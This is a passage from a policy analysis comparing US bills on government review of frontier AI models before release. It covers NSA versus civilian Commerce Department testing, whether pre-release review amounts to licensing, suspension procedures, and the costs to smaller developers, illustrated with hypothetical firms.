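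Gottheimer wants the NSA to review models because he thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. He has a point about clearances, since testers who don't know the most dangerous classified techniques can't easily check whether a model has reproduced them. But this is a better argument for giving the NSA a role in testing than for letting its recommendations decide whether a model is released.

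Americans for Responsible Innovation wants civilians in charge, with CAISI leading the development of mandatory requirements and a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. The main worry about the NSA is still that it may keep a flaw secret for its own use, and it publishes little. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report to a civilian department and to the public.

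A civilian agency may still lack independence. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would choose the new Under Secretary, and the White House has already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The FRONTIER Act would at least legally require developers to publish, so officials couldn't stop publication as quietly.

Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it authorises no money, and the fees it collects from developers would pay only for the register. An office without enough experts would have trouble judging which verifiers were competent, let alone whether their reports were right. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, about 10 times its current budget.

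The American AI Security Act is something of a compromise, because the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would do the testing. This partly addresses the complaint that the NSA both sets and applies the standard under the June order. Having the Commerce Department make the final decision as well would address that complaint better.

### Licensing by another name

The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but Gottheimer and Lawler's bill comes close to it. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to submit it, wait, and generally follow the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

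His better answer is that the bill sets a deadline, after which a developer could go ahead if the government hadn't responded. Under a true licensing system, the developer would have to wait for approval. Companies planning a large merger in the US similarly notify the government, usually wait 30 days and may then go ahead if it hasn't acted. To block a merger, though, the government normally has to convince a court. The bill would give the NSA's recommendations much more weight, so whether it amounts to licensing depends on what the NSA can demand in them and whether a developer can appeal.

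The deadline could let a dangerous model go on sale without a finished review if the NSA were short of staff in a week when three companies submitted models. Agencies might also protect themselves by recommending long lists of precautions on day 29.

The FRONTIER Act is much further from licensing, although a large developer would have to register before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The developer would only have to state its identity, location and ownership, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing a complete statement. A verifier couldn't veto a release either. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

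The Secretary's first order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. A longer order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one.

This procedure could reduce ad hoc licensing, such as the government's use of export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Officials who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to give reasons and meet deadlines. They could still avoid the procedure by claiming to act on other grounds.

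### The burden on smaller firms

Smaller developers complained that the White House left them out when it explained its voluntary framework to the biggest companies. With compulsory rules, the worry is instead that small developers would have to meet duties designed for much larger ones. Obernolte and Trahan use the tiers to address this. Trahan said the June draft, which also had tiers, was meant to address AI's dangers "without smothering American innovation".

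The July bill reduced the requirements further. The draft would have required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier and undergo a review at least twice a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The bill requires this only of very large developers, so Fen would need only the simpler annual audit. If each audit cost $2 million, which is a guess, three years of audits would take 10% of Fen's revenue over that period but would equal only 0.5% of its $1.2 billion in development spending, so Fen could afford them.

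Delay threatens Fen more than paperwork does. Fen spends about $33 million a month on development, so during a 60-day NSA review it would spend more than it has earned in three years. Much of that money would go on work it had to do anyway, and it could use the time to improve its next model. But a start-up whose investors are waiting for a first product can run out of cash during a delay, whereas Tarn can cover its costs with revenue from the models it already sells.

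Exempting small firms from the NSA's review would be risky, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. The compute threshold already excludes most companies. If Fen's model can write working attacks on hospital servers, having few customers doesn't make patients safer. Lawmakers could instead let small firms submit models while still finishing them, or have the NSA review those firms' models first. The government could also pay for the extra staff time.

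Size is a more sensible guide for audits of a company's procedures, since a firm with 80 employees has fewer records, teams and internal uses to examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation would set its thresholds at $100 million a year spent on computation to train frontier models, or $500 million in revenue. Meeting either would be enough, so the developer that raised $12 billion and sold nothing would not be exempt for lack of revenue.
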